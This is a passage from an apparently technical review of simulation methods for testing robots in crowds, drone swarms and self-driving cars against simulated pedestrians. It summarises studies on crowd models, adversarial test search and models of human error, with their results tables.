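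None of the robot experiments described below includes a panic. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight simulators for robots among people, none of which lists the panic model by name. One practical obstacle to using that model is that many crowd tests end as soon as the robot touches someone, so forces that arise after contact would not affect the result.

A test with the panic model could still be useful, for example to find out what happens if a cleaning robot stops in front of an exit during a fire alarm. Helbing and colleagues found that columns placed off-centre in front of an exit improved the flow of people and prevented dangerous pressure, but they also list fallen people among the things that slow an escape. A stalled robot could have either effect, depending on where it stopped.

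### Crowds built for testing robots

In *Crowd against the machine*, Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) set out to give robot developers a common test, with standard crowd scenarios and measures of both safety and efficiency. Both measures are needed because a robot could avoid most collisions by staying still. The researchers offered the first scenarios and some early results as evidence that the tool could serve as a benchmark, but did not claim to have found which robots are safe in a crowd.

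*HuNavSim* (2023) concentrates on how individual people react to a robot. Its simulated people can ignore the robot, keep away from it in fear, walk up to it out of curiosity or get in its way. These reactions test different parts of the robot's software. Frightened people make room, so they may hide a weakness in the robot's collision avoidance. Curious people leave the route the robot predicted. People who obstruct the robot may expose a controller that freezes or keeps dodging from side to side. They are hostile but are not adversarial actors, because their behaviour follows a fixed rule.

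To estimate a robot's failure rate from simulated crowds, a tester would need to know how common each behaviour is among real passers-by. The share who are curious or obstructive probably differs between a hospital and a street full of schoolchildren.

Xia and colleagues compare eight simulators, five of which, including HuNavSim, move people using social forces, ORCA or a choice of the two. They criticise these hand-written rules for producing jerky movement and too little variety. Their own simulator generates paths with a model trained on data and gives each person a body with 24 movable joints.

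### The invisible robot

Many researchers make the robot invisible to the crowd. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026), the simulated people use ORCA to avoid one another but walk as if the robot weren't there.

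The researchers made the simulated people not give way because their robots learn by reinforcement learning, and a robot trained among polite people can learn that everyone steps aside if it drives straight at them. That robot would reach its goal quickly in the simulator, but on a real street it would hit someone who was looking at a phone. If nobody in the simulator gives way, the robot has to do all the avoiding itself.

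Making the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians is therefore a fair way to test what happens around people who haven't noticed it. People may miss a robot because they are talking, walking backwards or carrying a box that blocks their view, or because the robot is too low for them to see. The child who turned back for her glove is a similar case, because her reason for turning had nothing to do with the robot.

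The same assumption removes every danger that begins with someone reacting to the robot. In such a simulation, nobody is startled and steps back into a cyclist, and no child runs up to touch the robot. A person and a robot can't both dodge to the same side and then both dodge back. The passengers' falls in Tallinn would not have occurred either, because the bus driver would not have braked for an invisible robot.

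It also distorts the collision rate. The software counts any contact as a collision, even if the robot has stopped and a person walks into it. Huck and colleagues excluded such cases from their factory tests. A robot using ORCA is at a particular disadvantage because it makes only half of each avoidance manoeuvre, and the simulated people don't make the other half.

Collision rates from these tests can't be applied to a real pavement, but they are useful for comparing robots in the same crowd. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arena with 20 people. The best robot collided in 2.9% of its trips, and a successful trip took about 17.5 seconds, so there was roughly one collision for every ten minutes of travel.

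Even these comparisons can mislead if the robot can avoid the crowd. Li and Garcke noticed that robots in a popular benchmark, CrowdNav++, sometimes left the 12-metre square where people were walking and re-entered it at the goal. This happened in 16% of successful trips with the benchmark's own learned controller and 32% with ORCA. When Li and Garcke added walls and counted touching one as a collision, the benchmark controller's success rate fell from 87% to about 75% after retraining with the walls. The success rate of their own controller, which plans five steps ahead, fell from 91% to 85%.

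### More people than in training

A robot that has learned to move among a few people may fail among many. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their controller with five people spread around a circle with a radius of 4 metres, and another with 20 people around a circle with a radius of 6 metres. The version trained with five people collided in 3.0% of runs with five people and 24.7% of runs with 20. The version trained with 20 people collided less often in both settings, in 2.4% of runs with five people and 9.8% of runs with 20.

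Their results also show why freezing should be counted separately from collisions. Among five people, a robot steered by social forces had the lowest collision rate, 1.4%, but ran out of time before reaching its goal in another 38.8% of runs. Among 20 people, it ran out of time in 69.1% of runs and collided in 16.5%. Standing still evidently did little to prevent collisions, perhaps because people who couldn't see the robot kept walking into it.

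These crowds are less dense than those in a busy corridor. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, note that a hospital corridor can hold up to two people per square metre at a change of shift. They trained robots in a 3-by-3-metre square with 11 to 16 people, and tested them with up to 21, or 2.33 per square metre. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

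| What steers the robot | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| The same controller without a cap on how many people it tracks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| Social forces | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| SARL, an earlier learned controller | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

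The second row shows a fault that appeared when the crowd was larger than any in training. This type of neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers gave it a set of slots, filled them with the nearest people in order of distance, and put a constant value in the empty ones. Training used at most 16 people, so the seventeenth slot always held the constant. When a seventeenth person appeared, that value changed for the first time, and the controller failed in about three quarters of runs. The cap keeps the slots beyond the sixteenth empty, so the network receives data only on the nearest people, plus a few summary figures about the rest of the crowd. Tests within the training range would have shown no difference between the two versions.

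Zhang and colleagues measured freezing as the share of time the robot spent almost stationary. With their controller, this stayed below 1% at every density, while the ORCA robot froze more as the square filled up. Their controller also reached its goal in more than 98% of runs, even with 21 people. But only 86.4% of the runs with 21 people were free of contact, so in about one run in eight the robot must have touched someone on the way to its goal. In a hospital corridor, a robot that stops may well be preferable to one that bumps into patients to get through.

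### The same robot in a different crowd

Yao and colleagues kept the number of people at 20 and varied how they behaved. They trained their robots among people who followed ORCA and tested them in three other crowds. In the first, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second. In the second, everyone followed a social force model, and in the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

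| What steers the robot | ORCA crowd, as in training | Some people rush | Social-force crowd | People in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.5 | 35.0 | 4.9 | 46.7 |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.8 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 18.1 |
| Yao and colleagues' controller | 2.9 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 5.7 |

Their controller predicts where each person will walk and checks its earlier predictions against what the person did. It leaves more room around people who have been hard to predict. This gave it the lowest collision rate in every crowd, but collisions were still about four times as frequent with people in a hurry.

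The choice of crowd model also changed which of the other two robots collided less often. The ORCA robot collided twice as often as CrowdNav++ in the ORCA crowd, but less often in the social-force crowd. Both crowd models are standard, so a developer could reasonably use either and reach opposite conclusions about which robot is safer. To decide between the robots, the developer would have to know which simulated crowd is more like the people the robot will meet.

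### How far the models match real crowds

Helbing and Molnár chose parameter values compatible with measurements of pedestrians, and the lanes and alternating flows in their simulations resemble real ones. This supports the model as a description of average movement. It is much weaker evidence about what one person does half a metre from a robot, because many different rules for individuals could produce similar lanes.

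Replaying recorded crowds avoids having to invent rules. SocNavBench, one of the simulators Xia and colleagues compared, moves its people along paths recorded from real pedestrians. But recorded people can't respond to a robot that wasn't there, so the robot is again invisible to them. Like the radar data behind the aircraft models, the recordings also contain very few emergencies.

The clearest gap in the data is on crushes. Helbing and colleagues couldn't find suitable data on escape panics to test their model quantitatively, so they fitted it to measured flows through bottlenecks, such as 0.73 people per second through a one-metre door when people want to walk at about 0.8 metres per second. The simulated jams, pressures and injuries when people want to move at 5 metres per second are therefore extrapolated from calm conditions, though some features, including arch-shaped blockages at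 exits and people overlooking doors, agree with accounts of real disasters.

Falls are missing because most of these simulations represent people as circles, which can't trip. They treat catching a foot on a knee-high delivery robot and falling the same as brushing against it with a sleeve. Helbing and colleagues left falling people to later models. Simulated bodies with joints, like those in NavIsaacLab, could in principle stumble, but Xia and colleagues trained theirs to follow planned paths with natural movements rather than to lose their balance.

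People in the simulators reverse direction suddenly, and probably far too often. In Li and Garcke's tests, each person has a 50% chance every second of choosing a new destination, so people change their minds every two seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues let everyone reach a new velocity instantly, whereas a real person has to slow down and turn, which gives a robot some warning. Both choices make the crowd harder to predict, which is useful for finding faults. But Li and Garcke chose the 50% to keep the crowd moving and did not measure it in a real crowd, so there is no true rate for reweighting the results.

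## Simulated swarms and unwanted group behaviour

The people in crowd models mostly try to keep away from one another. The members of a flock or swarm also try to stay together. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, wrote the best-known model of such movement in 1986. He called his simulated birds "boids", and each one follows three rules:

- *Separation*: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
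- *Alignment*: steer towards the neighbours' average heading.
- *Cohesion*: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

Boids have no leader and no plan for the whole flock, so the flock emerges from the rules each boid follows. Engineers who use these rules to control robots can add rules for avoiding obstacles and heading for a goal.

Such rules can cause a crash even when every drone obeys them. Suppose a flock is flying alongside a wall, and each drone adds up its rules as pushes of fixed strength. The wall pushes the nearest drone away with 2 units. Cohesion pulls it towards the rest of the flock, which is also away from the wall, with 1 unit. Each neighbour within two metres pushes it towards the wall with 1 unit. Alignment has no effect because all the drones are flying parallel to the wall. With one neighbour in range, the net push is 2 units away from the wall. With four, it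 is 1 unit towards the wall, and the drone crashes. A test with two drones would not reveal this problem, because each drone would have at most one neighbour.

### Swarms as surroundings and swarms under test

Testers can expose a single robot to a simulated swarm, for example to see how an inspection drone copes with a flock of gulls. They can also test the swarm itself, to see whether the group does something its designers didn't intend.

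Very little published work seems to test a robot with a swarm as its surroundings. None of the studies below tests a robot moving through a flock of simulated birds. The closest is a York study of unmanned aircraft that counts only the dangers to one of the aircraft.

There is more work on swarms as the system under test, but not much. Wei, Timmis and Alexander wrote in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2017) that there was very little literature on the subject. Several research groups have since published automatic tests for drone swarms.

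### Obstacles that split a flock

Wei and colleagues tested ten simulated ground robots that used flocking rules to cross a square arena six metres wide towards a light. They used a *genetic algorithm* to choose the size, position and angle of the obstacles. This kind of search imitates natural selection by scoring a population of candidate tests, combining and slightly altering the better ones, and repeating the process for many generations.

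A test scored highly if the robots flocked badly, which the researchers measured in two ways. *Angular order* is 1 if all the robots face the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. *Positional order* is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of robots in group i. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for an intact flock and 1 for a flock split into two groups of five.

The researchers sorted the splits into 20 types by how the separating groups differed in speed and direction. With 8,000 simulated runs for each method, the evolved obstacles produced 17 of these types, including all nine that random obstacles produced.

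These are 17 ways for a flock to split, and several may have the same cause, so the software did not necessarily have 17 faults. Splits were also to be expected, because the published flocking method that Wei and colleagues extended could not always keep a swarm together. The researchers ignored collisions between robots, so their scores do not show whether any of the splits was dangerous.

### Learning to confuse a rescue team

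Unlike a fixed obstacle, another robot can move into the way at the worst moment. In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006), Kidney and Denzinger, of the University of Calgary, used a genetic search to teach a group of tester agents to bring out unwanted behaviour in another group. The tested group was a pair of agents that students had written for a course assignment. Both agents worked in ARES 2, a simplified simulation of a city after an earthquake, where robots dig survivors out of the rubble. Some survivors need two or more robots to dig at the same place in the same round, and these robots may belong to different teams.

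Two tester agents shared the city with the students' agents for 50 rounds. The search controlled everything the testers did, so each candidate was two lists of 50 actions, such as moving, digging and rescuing. The search used only seven candidates at a time, for ten generations, because one simulation took about 200 seconds and a whole search about five hours. To make new candidates, the program swapped parts of two candidates' lists or changed the actions in one round. It could also focus on the actions just before the students' team scored, since a different action there might have prevented the rescue.

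The testers' score was the sum, over all rounds, of the number of survivors the students' team had rescued so far, and the search looked for the lowest possible score. A rescue in round 10 added 41 to the total, and one in round 50 added 1. In a separate set of searches, the testers tried to help the students' team, and the scoring also favoured staying close to it.

The table gives the points the students' team scored, or the better score for two copies of the team. Kidney and Denzinger designed the first three cities and generated the others at random.

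| City | Students' team alone | Two copies of the team | With testers that help | With testers that hinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

A team can score low alongside unhelpful agents through no fault of its own, because two robots can't rescue a survivor who needs three. But in the first and third designed cities, the students' team did far worse alongside them than it did alone, so lack of help can't explain the low scores.

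Kidney and Denzinger examined these runs and found that the team had broken down. When a tester came near, the students' agents didn't try to dig out survivors they could have rescued alone. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had enough energy and time for more rescues. In the other cities, the agents detected that they were getting no cooperation and planned to work by themselves.

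The study covers one student team and does not compare its testers with testers that acted at random, which might have caused the same confusion. It does show that testers can be much simpler than the agents they test, since these followed a fixed list of actions and could not react to anything.

### Evolving conflicts between unmanned aircraft

Zou, Alexander and McDermid, at York, applied a similar search to aircraft. Their 2014 paper, *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search*, looked for encounters that the avoidance software of unmanned aircraft could not handle. That method was best suited to encounters between two aircraft. Their 2016 paper, *A Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution*, extended it to groups of up to eleven small drones of the kind that might deliver parcels.

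Every drone used ORCA-3D to avoid the others. ORCA-3D is a three-dimensional version of the ORCA rules that steer many simulated pedestrians. An incident meant that two drones were less than 20 metres apart both horizontally and vertically, which is a loss of safe separation but not necessarily a collision.

One drone, the *own-ship*, always started at the same point and flew level at 5 metres per second. Seven numbers described each of the others, called intruders:

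- the time until it would be closest to the own-ship if neither manoeuvred
- its horizontal distance, direction and relative height at that moment
- its ground speed, heading and vertical speed

The program worked backwards from these numbers to a starting position. In one published example, the intruder will be 8 metres directly above the own-ship after 18 seconds, flying in the same direction at 10 metres per second and climbing at 1 metre per second. In that time the own-ship covers 90 metres, while the intruder covers 180 metres and climbs 18, so the intruder must start 90 metres behind the own-ship and 10 metres below it.

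An encounter was a list of one to ten such intruders. The genetic algorithm could swap intruders between two encounters, remove an intruder, or change some of an intruder's numbers.

Each encounter received two scores. The first was 1/(1 + p), where p is the total number of metres by which the drones' horizontal and vertical separations exceeded the 20-metre limits at their closest, so an incident scores 1. The second was 1 − (n − 2)/9, where n is the number of drones. If four drones come no closer than 30 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically, p is 10 and the scores are 0.09 and 0.78.

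The second score stands in for probability, on the assumption that encounters between a few drones are more common than encounters between many. Zou and colleagues did not combine the two scores. The search favoured an encounter if no other encounter did at least as well on both scores and better on one.

For comparison, the researchers generated five sets of 100,000 random encounters of 2 to 11 drones. None of the 500,000 encounters led to an incident. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the incident rate among such encounters is six in a million. Zou and colleagues note that ORCA-3D appeared very likely to be able to handle more than 11 drones.

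The evolutionary search also simulated 100,000 encounters in each of five attempts, three of which found incidents. In the simplest incident, which involved four drones, the own-ship descended because two intruders were above it, while a third was climbing towards it from below. The other drones seem to have left the own-ship without a safe way out. The three-aircraft failures of ACAS X came from contradictory messages between aircraft, but these drones broadcast only their position, speed and size.

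Only one attempt found this case. Two others found incidents with nine or more intruders, and two found none. If the researchers had run only the first search, they would have concluded that the smallest dangerous group was ten drones.

Zou and colleagues left the exact cause of the incident to further analysis. They had rewritten ORCA-3D in another programming language for their simulator, so their version may contain a mistake. They also ignored incidents between two intruders, including any that the own-ship's avoidance manoeuvre might have caused. The study did not include flight tests.

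### A stranger or a faulty member in the swarm

Tests of a drone swarm often introduce something its designers did not plan for. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), Jung, Ahad and colleagues describe a program that adds an outside drone to a simulated mission and varies where it flies. The outside drone tries to disturb the swarm without touching it. After each run, the program repeats the mission without the outside drone to measure how much it influenced the swarm, then looks for new kinds of influence.

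Jung and colleagues found 42 flaws in four swarm programs, and the developers confirmed all of them. In one case, four drones were carrying an object on strings. Each drone calculated its direction by adding a push towards the destination, a push away from the outside drone and a push away from a moving obstacle. For the leader, the sum pointed straight at the obstacle. As in the example of the wall, pushes that were each sensible added up to a bad direction. When the researchers reproduced the crash with real drones in their laboratory, the leader hit the obstacle and the whole swarm fell to the ground.

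In *RSFuzz*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed the outside drone more carefully. Their program measures how close the swarm is to breaking limits on, for example, speed and distance to obstacles and neighbours. It simulates several positions for the outside drone and chooses the one that brings the swarm closest to breaking those limits.

In one program that moves drones in formation, a swarm of four failed in one of 50 undisturbed missions, or 2%. With an outside drone placed at random near the swarm, the swarm failed in 278 of 2,000 missions, or 14%. When the search chose where to place the outside drone, the swarm failed in 1,803 of 2,000, or 90%. These figures don't estimate real accident rates, because even the randomly placed drone stayed close to the swarm, which a passing hobbyist's drone would rarely do. Another version of the search, which lets outside drones appear instantly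 in new positions, raised the failure rate to 97%, but no real drone can move like that.

The search found 24 flaws in this program and Jung and colleagues' method found 20, but the search missed three that make a swarm stall or slow down, because the drones always crashed before they could run out of time. As with the simulated factory workers, the measure of danger determined which failures the search could find.

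Zhou and colleagues reproduced some of the failures with small real drones. They describe one in which a drone swerved to avoid the stranger and hit its neighbour. One part of the software assigned positions in the formation and another avoided obstacles, but neither took the other's task into account. They don't report how many attempts the collision took.

One member of a swarm can also endanger the others. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes two programs that search for situations in which a false satellite position for one drone could make others collide. One program succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average, and the other in 60.2% with one swarm-control method and 86.5% with another. Both succeeded more often with larger swarms or larger position errors. The study is about deliberate deception, but a drone with a defective receiver might mislead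 its neighbours in a similar way.

### Why a small test need not predict a large swarm

Moylan (2020) explains in *Never feed it after midnight*, a paper on simulated tests of driverless vehicles, that a system's emergent behaviour cannot be predicted by examining its parts. Moylan adds that human drivers react differently from one another, which limits the harm, while vehicles with the same software react alike. A swarm puts many copies of the same software in the same place, so one misjudgement can affect them all at once.

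The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the swarm. Four drones form 6 pairs, eight form 28, and twenty form 190. Each drone has more neighbours to avoid, and avoiding one may bring it closer to another.

Zhou and colleagues' results for the formation program show the main danger changing as the swarm grows:

| Drones in the swarm | Missions that failed | Failures that were collisions between drones | Failures that were crashes into obstacles |
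|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 6 | 93% | 34% | 66% |
| 8 | 99% | 68% | 32% |

An engineer who tested only four drones would try to improve how they avoid obstacles, but with eight, keeping the drones apart is more urgent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the program's inability to satisfy so many safety distances at once.

The pattern doesn't hold for every program. In another, collisions between drones made up 76% of failures with six drones, 56% with eight and 68% with ten, so engineers can't rely on a trend from small swarms to predict what a larger one will do.

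A test of a single drone can miss faults that appear only when several fly together. The third program that Zhou and colleagues tested coordinates a search for survivors. Its designers had not treated collisions between drones as failures or included any way to avoid them. All the drones took off from the same point, and every failure in the first 200 runs was a collision between them. The researchers then excluded these collisions, so their later figures for this program cover only crashes into obstacles and missions that took too long.

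A larger swarm can also perform better. Without an outside drone, the same program completed its mission in an average of 715 seconds with ten drones and 343 seconds with twenty.

Testing a swarm at its operating size is the obvious remedy, but it can take a great deal of computing. Jung and colleagues' method measures the influence of each drone or object by repeating the simulation without it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a 700-second mission with 15 drones would need 1,400 × 19, or 26,600, additional simulations for every test. Their own method avoids these repetitions, but it recalculates the drones' influence on one another as they move, and they warn that this computation may make it impractical for larger swarms.

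## Pedestrians who misjudge, take risks or break rules

The simulated pedestrians in the car tests so far step into the road at random, under a fixed rule or because a search program sends them there. Real pedestrians often step out by mistake, because they think the car is slower than it is, expect the driver to stop, or have crossed at the same forbidden spot many times without harm. Methods for simulating these mistakes range from adjusting a single number to imitating a person's eyesight, reaction time and beliefs about the driver.

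### Noisy choice

In a *noisy choice* model, the actor usually takes the best option but sometimes takes a worse one. The modeller assigns a utility, U(a), that measures how good each action *a* is for the actor. The probability of the action, P(a), is proportional to exp(βU(a)). The number β determines how reliably the actor picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the actor comes closer to always choosing the best one.

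Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb can wait, which costs a short delay (U = −1), or cross in front of an approaching car, which is dangerous (U = −3). The probability of crossing is

exp(−3β) / (exp(−β) + exp(−3β)).

The pedestrian crosses 27% of the time with β = 0.5 and 1.8% of the time with β = 2. If the car is closer, so that crossing has a utility of −6, these probabilities fall to 7.6% and about 1 in 22,000.

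A simulated pedestrian who makes worse mistakes less often is more realistic than one who picks any move with equal probability. The modeller can also represent rule-breaking by subtracting a penalty from the utility of crossing against a red light, and making that penalty smaller for some pedestrians.

A value of β means little unless the modeller also states how often the pedestrian chooses. If the program makes a new choice every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian with β = 2 has ten chances to step out in three seconds, and the probability of crossing rises from 1.8% to 17%. The model also treats crossing by mistake and waiting by mistake as equally likely, although real pedestrians often make one error more than the other. If crossing were the better option by the same margin, this pedestrian would wait by mistake 1.8% of the time.

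### Wrong guesses about the driver

Pedestrians can step out at a dangerous moment because they guess wrong about what the driver will do next. Economists developed *level-k* models to describe people who think only a few steps ahead about one another's choices. A level-0 actor ignores the other person. A level-1 actor assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 actor assumes the other is at level 1, and so on.

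Suppose level-0 road users keep going. A level-1 pedestrian expects the driver to keep going and waits, while a level-1 driver expects the same of the pedestrian and brakes. A level-2 pedestrian expects the driver to brake and steps out, while a level-2 driver expects the pedestrian to wait and doesn't slow down. If a level-2 pedestrian meets a level-2 driver, they collide, although both reasoned sensibly from what they believed.

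A tester could use this to simulate pedestrians who think driverless cars always stop. These pedestrians would be hit whenever they met a car that didn't brake, whereas with noisy choice this collision would happen only occasionally. But laboratory games don't show how many real pedestrians reason this way.

### Distorted risks

People also give risks the wrong weight. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight that people give to an outcome with probability p:

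w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman studied people's choices between gambles and estimated a γ of 0.69 for losses. A loss with a probability of 1 in 1,000 then has a weight of 0.0084, more than eight times its probability. A simulated pedestrian with this γ would be more cautious than the danger justifies.

But the people in those experiments read the probabilities, while pedestrians mostly learn about traffic by crossing roads. Someone who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm at each of 500 crossings has a 61% chance of never being harmed, and may conclude that there is no danger. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. A modeller who copied γ from the gambling experiments could therefore create pedestrians who overestimate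 rare dangers when real ones tend to underestimate them.

### Errors of eyesight and timing

A more psychological approach is to model what the pedestrian sees. In *Explaining human interactions on the road* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues combined separate psychological theories into one model, now known as COMMOTIONS. They chose five things drivers and pedestrians do at crossings, such as pedestrians slowing down before they cross in front of a car, and looked for the simplest set of mechanisms that would reproduce as many of them as possible.

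The COMMOTIONS pedestrian estimates the car's movement from noisy vision. For each possible change of walking speed, it calculates the value of passing before the car and of passing after it. Progress adds to the value, while danger, effort and breaking the priority rules reduce it. It also estimates what the driver will do. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023), which applies the model to pairs of cars, explains that each road user assumes the other is more likely to act in its own interest. The pedestrian changes speed only once enough evidence for the change has built up.

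When Markkula and colleagues added noise to the values of simulated pedestrians' actions, the pedestrians sped up and slowed down about equally, with no clear influence from the approaching car. When they instead added noise to what the pedestrians saw, the pedestrians hesitated in front of the car, as real ones do.

The difference arises because errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to clear the lane and thinks the car will arrive in 4 seconds, give or take 1.5. If the car takes 5.5 seconds, she gains nothing from the extra time, but if it takes 2.5 seconds, it hits her. A pedestrian who allows for both possibilities will tend to slow down, and will hurry if she does cross.

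Markkula and colleagues used a virtual-reality experiment to narrow down the candidate models. In a total of 7,200 trials, sixty people decided whether to cross between approaching cars. The researchers then checked the final model's predictions against a second experiment. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* likewise concludes that simple rational models can't explain how drivers affect one another.

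*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to roads with several lanes and many cars. Its simulated pedestrian notices only some of the cars nearby and misjudges their distance. It reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and takes about 0.35 seconds to carry out a change of movement. Within these limits, it learns through reinforcement learning when to stop, walk, run or step back. The paper reports that the model reproduces all ten habits used to validate it, which earlier studies had found in real pedestrians, such as accepting smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait.

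Another of these habits is a systematic mistake in judging approaching cars. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and a car 80 metres away at 20 metres per second will both arrive in four seconds. Some studies find that people are more willing to cross in front of the faster car, perhaps because it is farther away, even though it would hit them harder. Undirected random noise can't reproduce this bias. By the researchers' own count, the standard pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator shows three of the ten habits, and a "suicidal" pedestrian that other researchers trained to collide with cars shows none.

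### Searching for the wrong moment to cross

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) used the COMMOTIONS pedestrian model to test a car. Markkula, who led the model's development, was one of the researchers. Each simulation had one pedestrian at a zebra crossing and one car approaching at 30 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. For each of these four gaps, the researchers ran five simulated individuals four times each.

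They compared this pedestrian with CARLA's standard one, which heads for its destination and dodges nearby objects but has no model of deciding whether to cross. The car used either CARLA's own controller or Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers measured four things:

- how often the car and pedestrian collided
- how often the pedestrian crossed before the car (*gap acceptance*)
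- the time between one of them passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it (*post-encroachment time*)
- how often the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s²

The COMMOTIONS pedestrian crossed first in about 10% of runs when the car was 6 seconds away and in nearly all runs when it was 18 seconds away. Studies have found that real pedestrians also cross first more often when the car is further away, and this match is the simulation study's main evidence that the COMMOTIONS pedestrian is realistic. The CARLA pedestrian showed no clear trend. At 6 seconds, the car with CARLA's controller braked hard in more than 80% of runs with the CARLA pedestrian and in under 20% with the COMMOTIONS pedestrian.

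The CARLA pedestrian also collided with the car several times, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrian never did. There were only 80 runs with each car controller, though, so by the 3/n rule the COMMOTIONS pedestrian's true collision rate with each could be nearly 4%. Fewer collisions don't make a pedestrian more realistic, and the researchers did not compare these runs with recordings of people at a similar crossing.

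To find dangerous encounters, the researchers next drew 100 simulated pedestrians who differed in perception, decision-making and movement. For each one, they used *Bayesian optimisation* to search for the starting time, between 6 and 18 seconds, that gave the shortest post-encroachment time. This method fits a curve to the results so far and uses it to choose the next value to try. The search controlled only the timing of the encounter, and the model determined everything the pedestrian did. In adaptive stress testing, the search also chooses the actor's movements.

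Eight of the 100 individuals had a dangerous encounter, which the researchers defined as one with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds. Most of these encounters began when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, but the same individuals often crossed safely at the same timings. Because the search kept the worst of 60 runs for each person, the result doesn't mean that 8% of pedestrians are dangerous.

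### Tuning the car against different pedestrians

The researchers then adjusted the distance at which CARLA's controller makes an emergency stop. They looked for the setting, between 4 and 25 metres, that cost the car the least time without allowing any dangerous encounter or hard braking. They did this separately with three sets of pedestrians:

- the eight individuals with dangerous encounters, at their most dangerous timings
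- the same number of COMMOTIONS individuals at random timings
- the same number of runs with a rule-based "jaywalker", which may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back

Finally, they tested each version of the car with the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at his or her most dangerous timing.

| Pedestrians used for tuning | Mean post-encroachment time | Shortest post-encroachment time | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
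|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original car) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the car against the jaywalker removed the dangerous encounters, but the car braked much too early, making the ride slower and less comfortable. Tuning it against random encounters gave the smoothest ride but left at least one dangerous encounter. Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that tuning against dangerous but human-like encounters gives the best balance.

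However, the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the eight dangerous encounters used for tuning were also among the 100 in the final test. Eight random encounters are also a small sample, and another eight might have included a difficult one. The time difference was only a fifth of a second per encounter, so the better argument against the jaywalker is that it more than doubled the share of runs with hard braking.

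The study provides little information about rule-breaking, since pedestrians normally have priority at a zebra crossing and CARLA's controller does not actively give way to them. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and it leaves out groups, eye contact and obstructed views.

### Learning from recorded conflicts

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings instead of psychological theory. The researchers selected 336 encounters from drone videos of intersections. In each one, a car and a pedestrian were at some point less than five seconds from a collision if both continued on their curved paths. The researchers preferred this measure to post-encroachment time, which is undefined if a frightened pedestrian retreats to the kerb and the paths never cross.

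One agent controlled the car and another controlled the pedestrian. Both first learned to reproduce the recorded movements and then trained in the CARLA simulator, where a collision subtracted 200 points and reaching the destination added 100. The two agents then generated about 198,000 encounters between right-turning cars and pedestrians.

Pu and colleagues validated their agents more directly than the COMMOTIONS study validated its zebra-crossing runs. They tested the agents on 67 recorded encounters kept out of training, and the predicted positions were off by an average of 7 centimetres. A version of the social force model fitted to the same recordings was off by 2.1 metres. The generated encounters also came about as close to collision as the recorded ones, with a median of 2.01 seconds in both sets, and pedestrians gave way in similar circumstances.

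The researchers also showed 12 short videos to 51 people with a background in transport engineering or a related field, and excluded seven whose ratings seemed careless or biased. The remaining 44 rated the generated encounters as realistic as the recorded ones, at about 4 out of 5, and rated CARLA's standard ones at about 2.4. The test covered only four situations. The videos showed them all from above, so viewers could judge the paths but not details such as where a pedestrian was looking.

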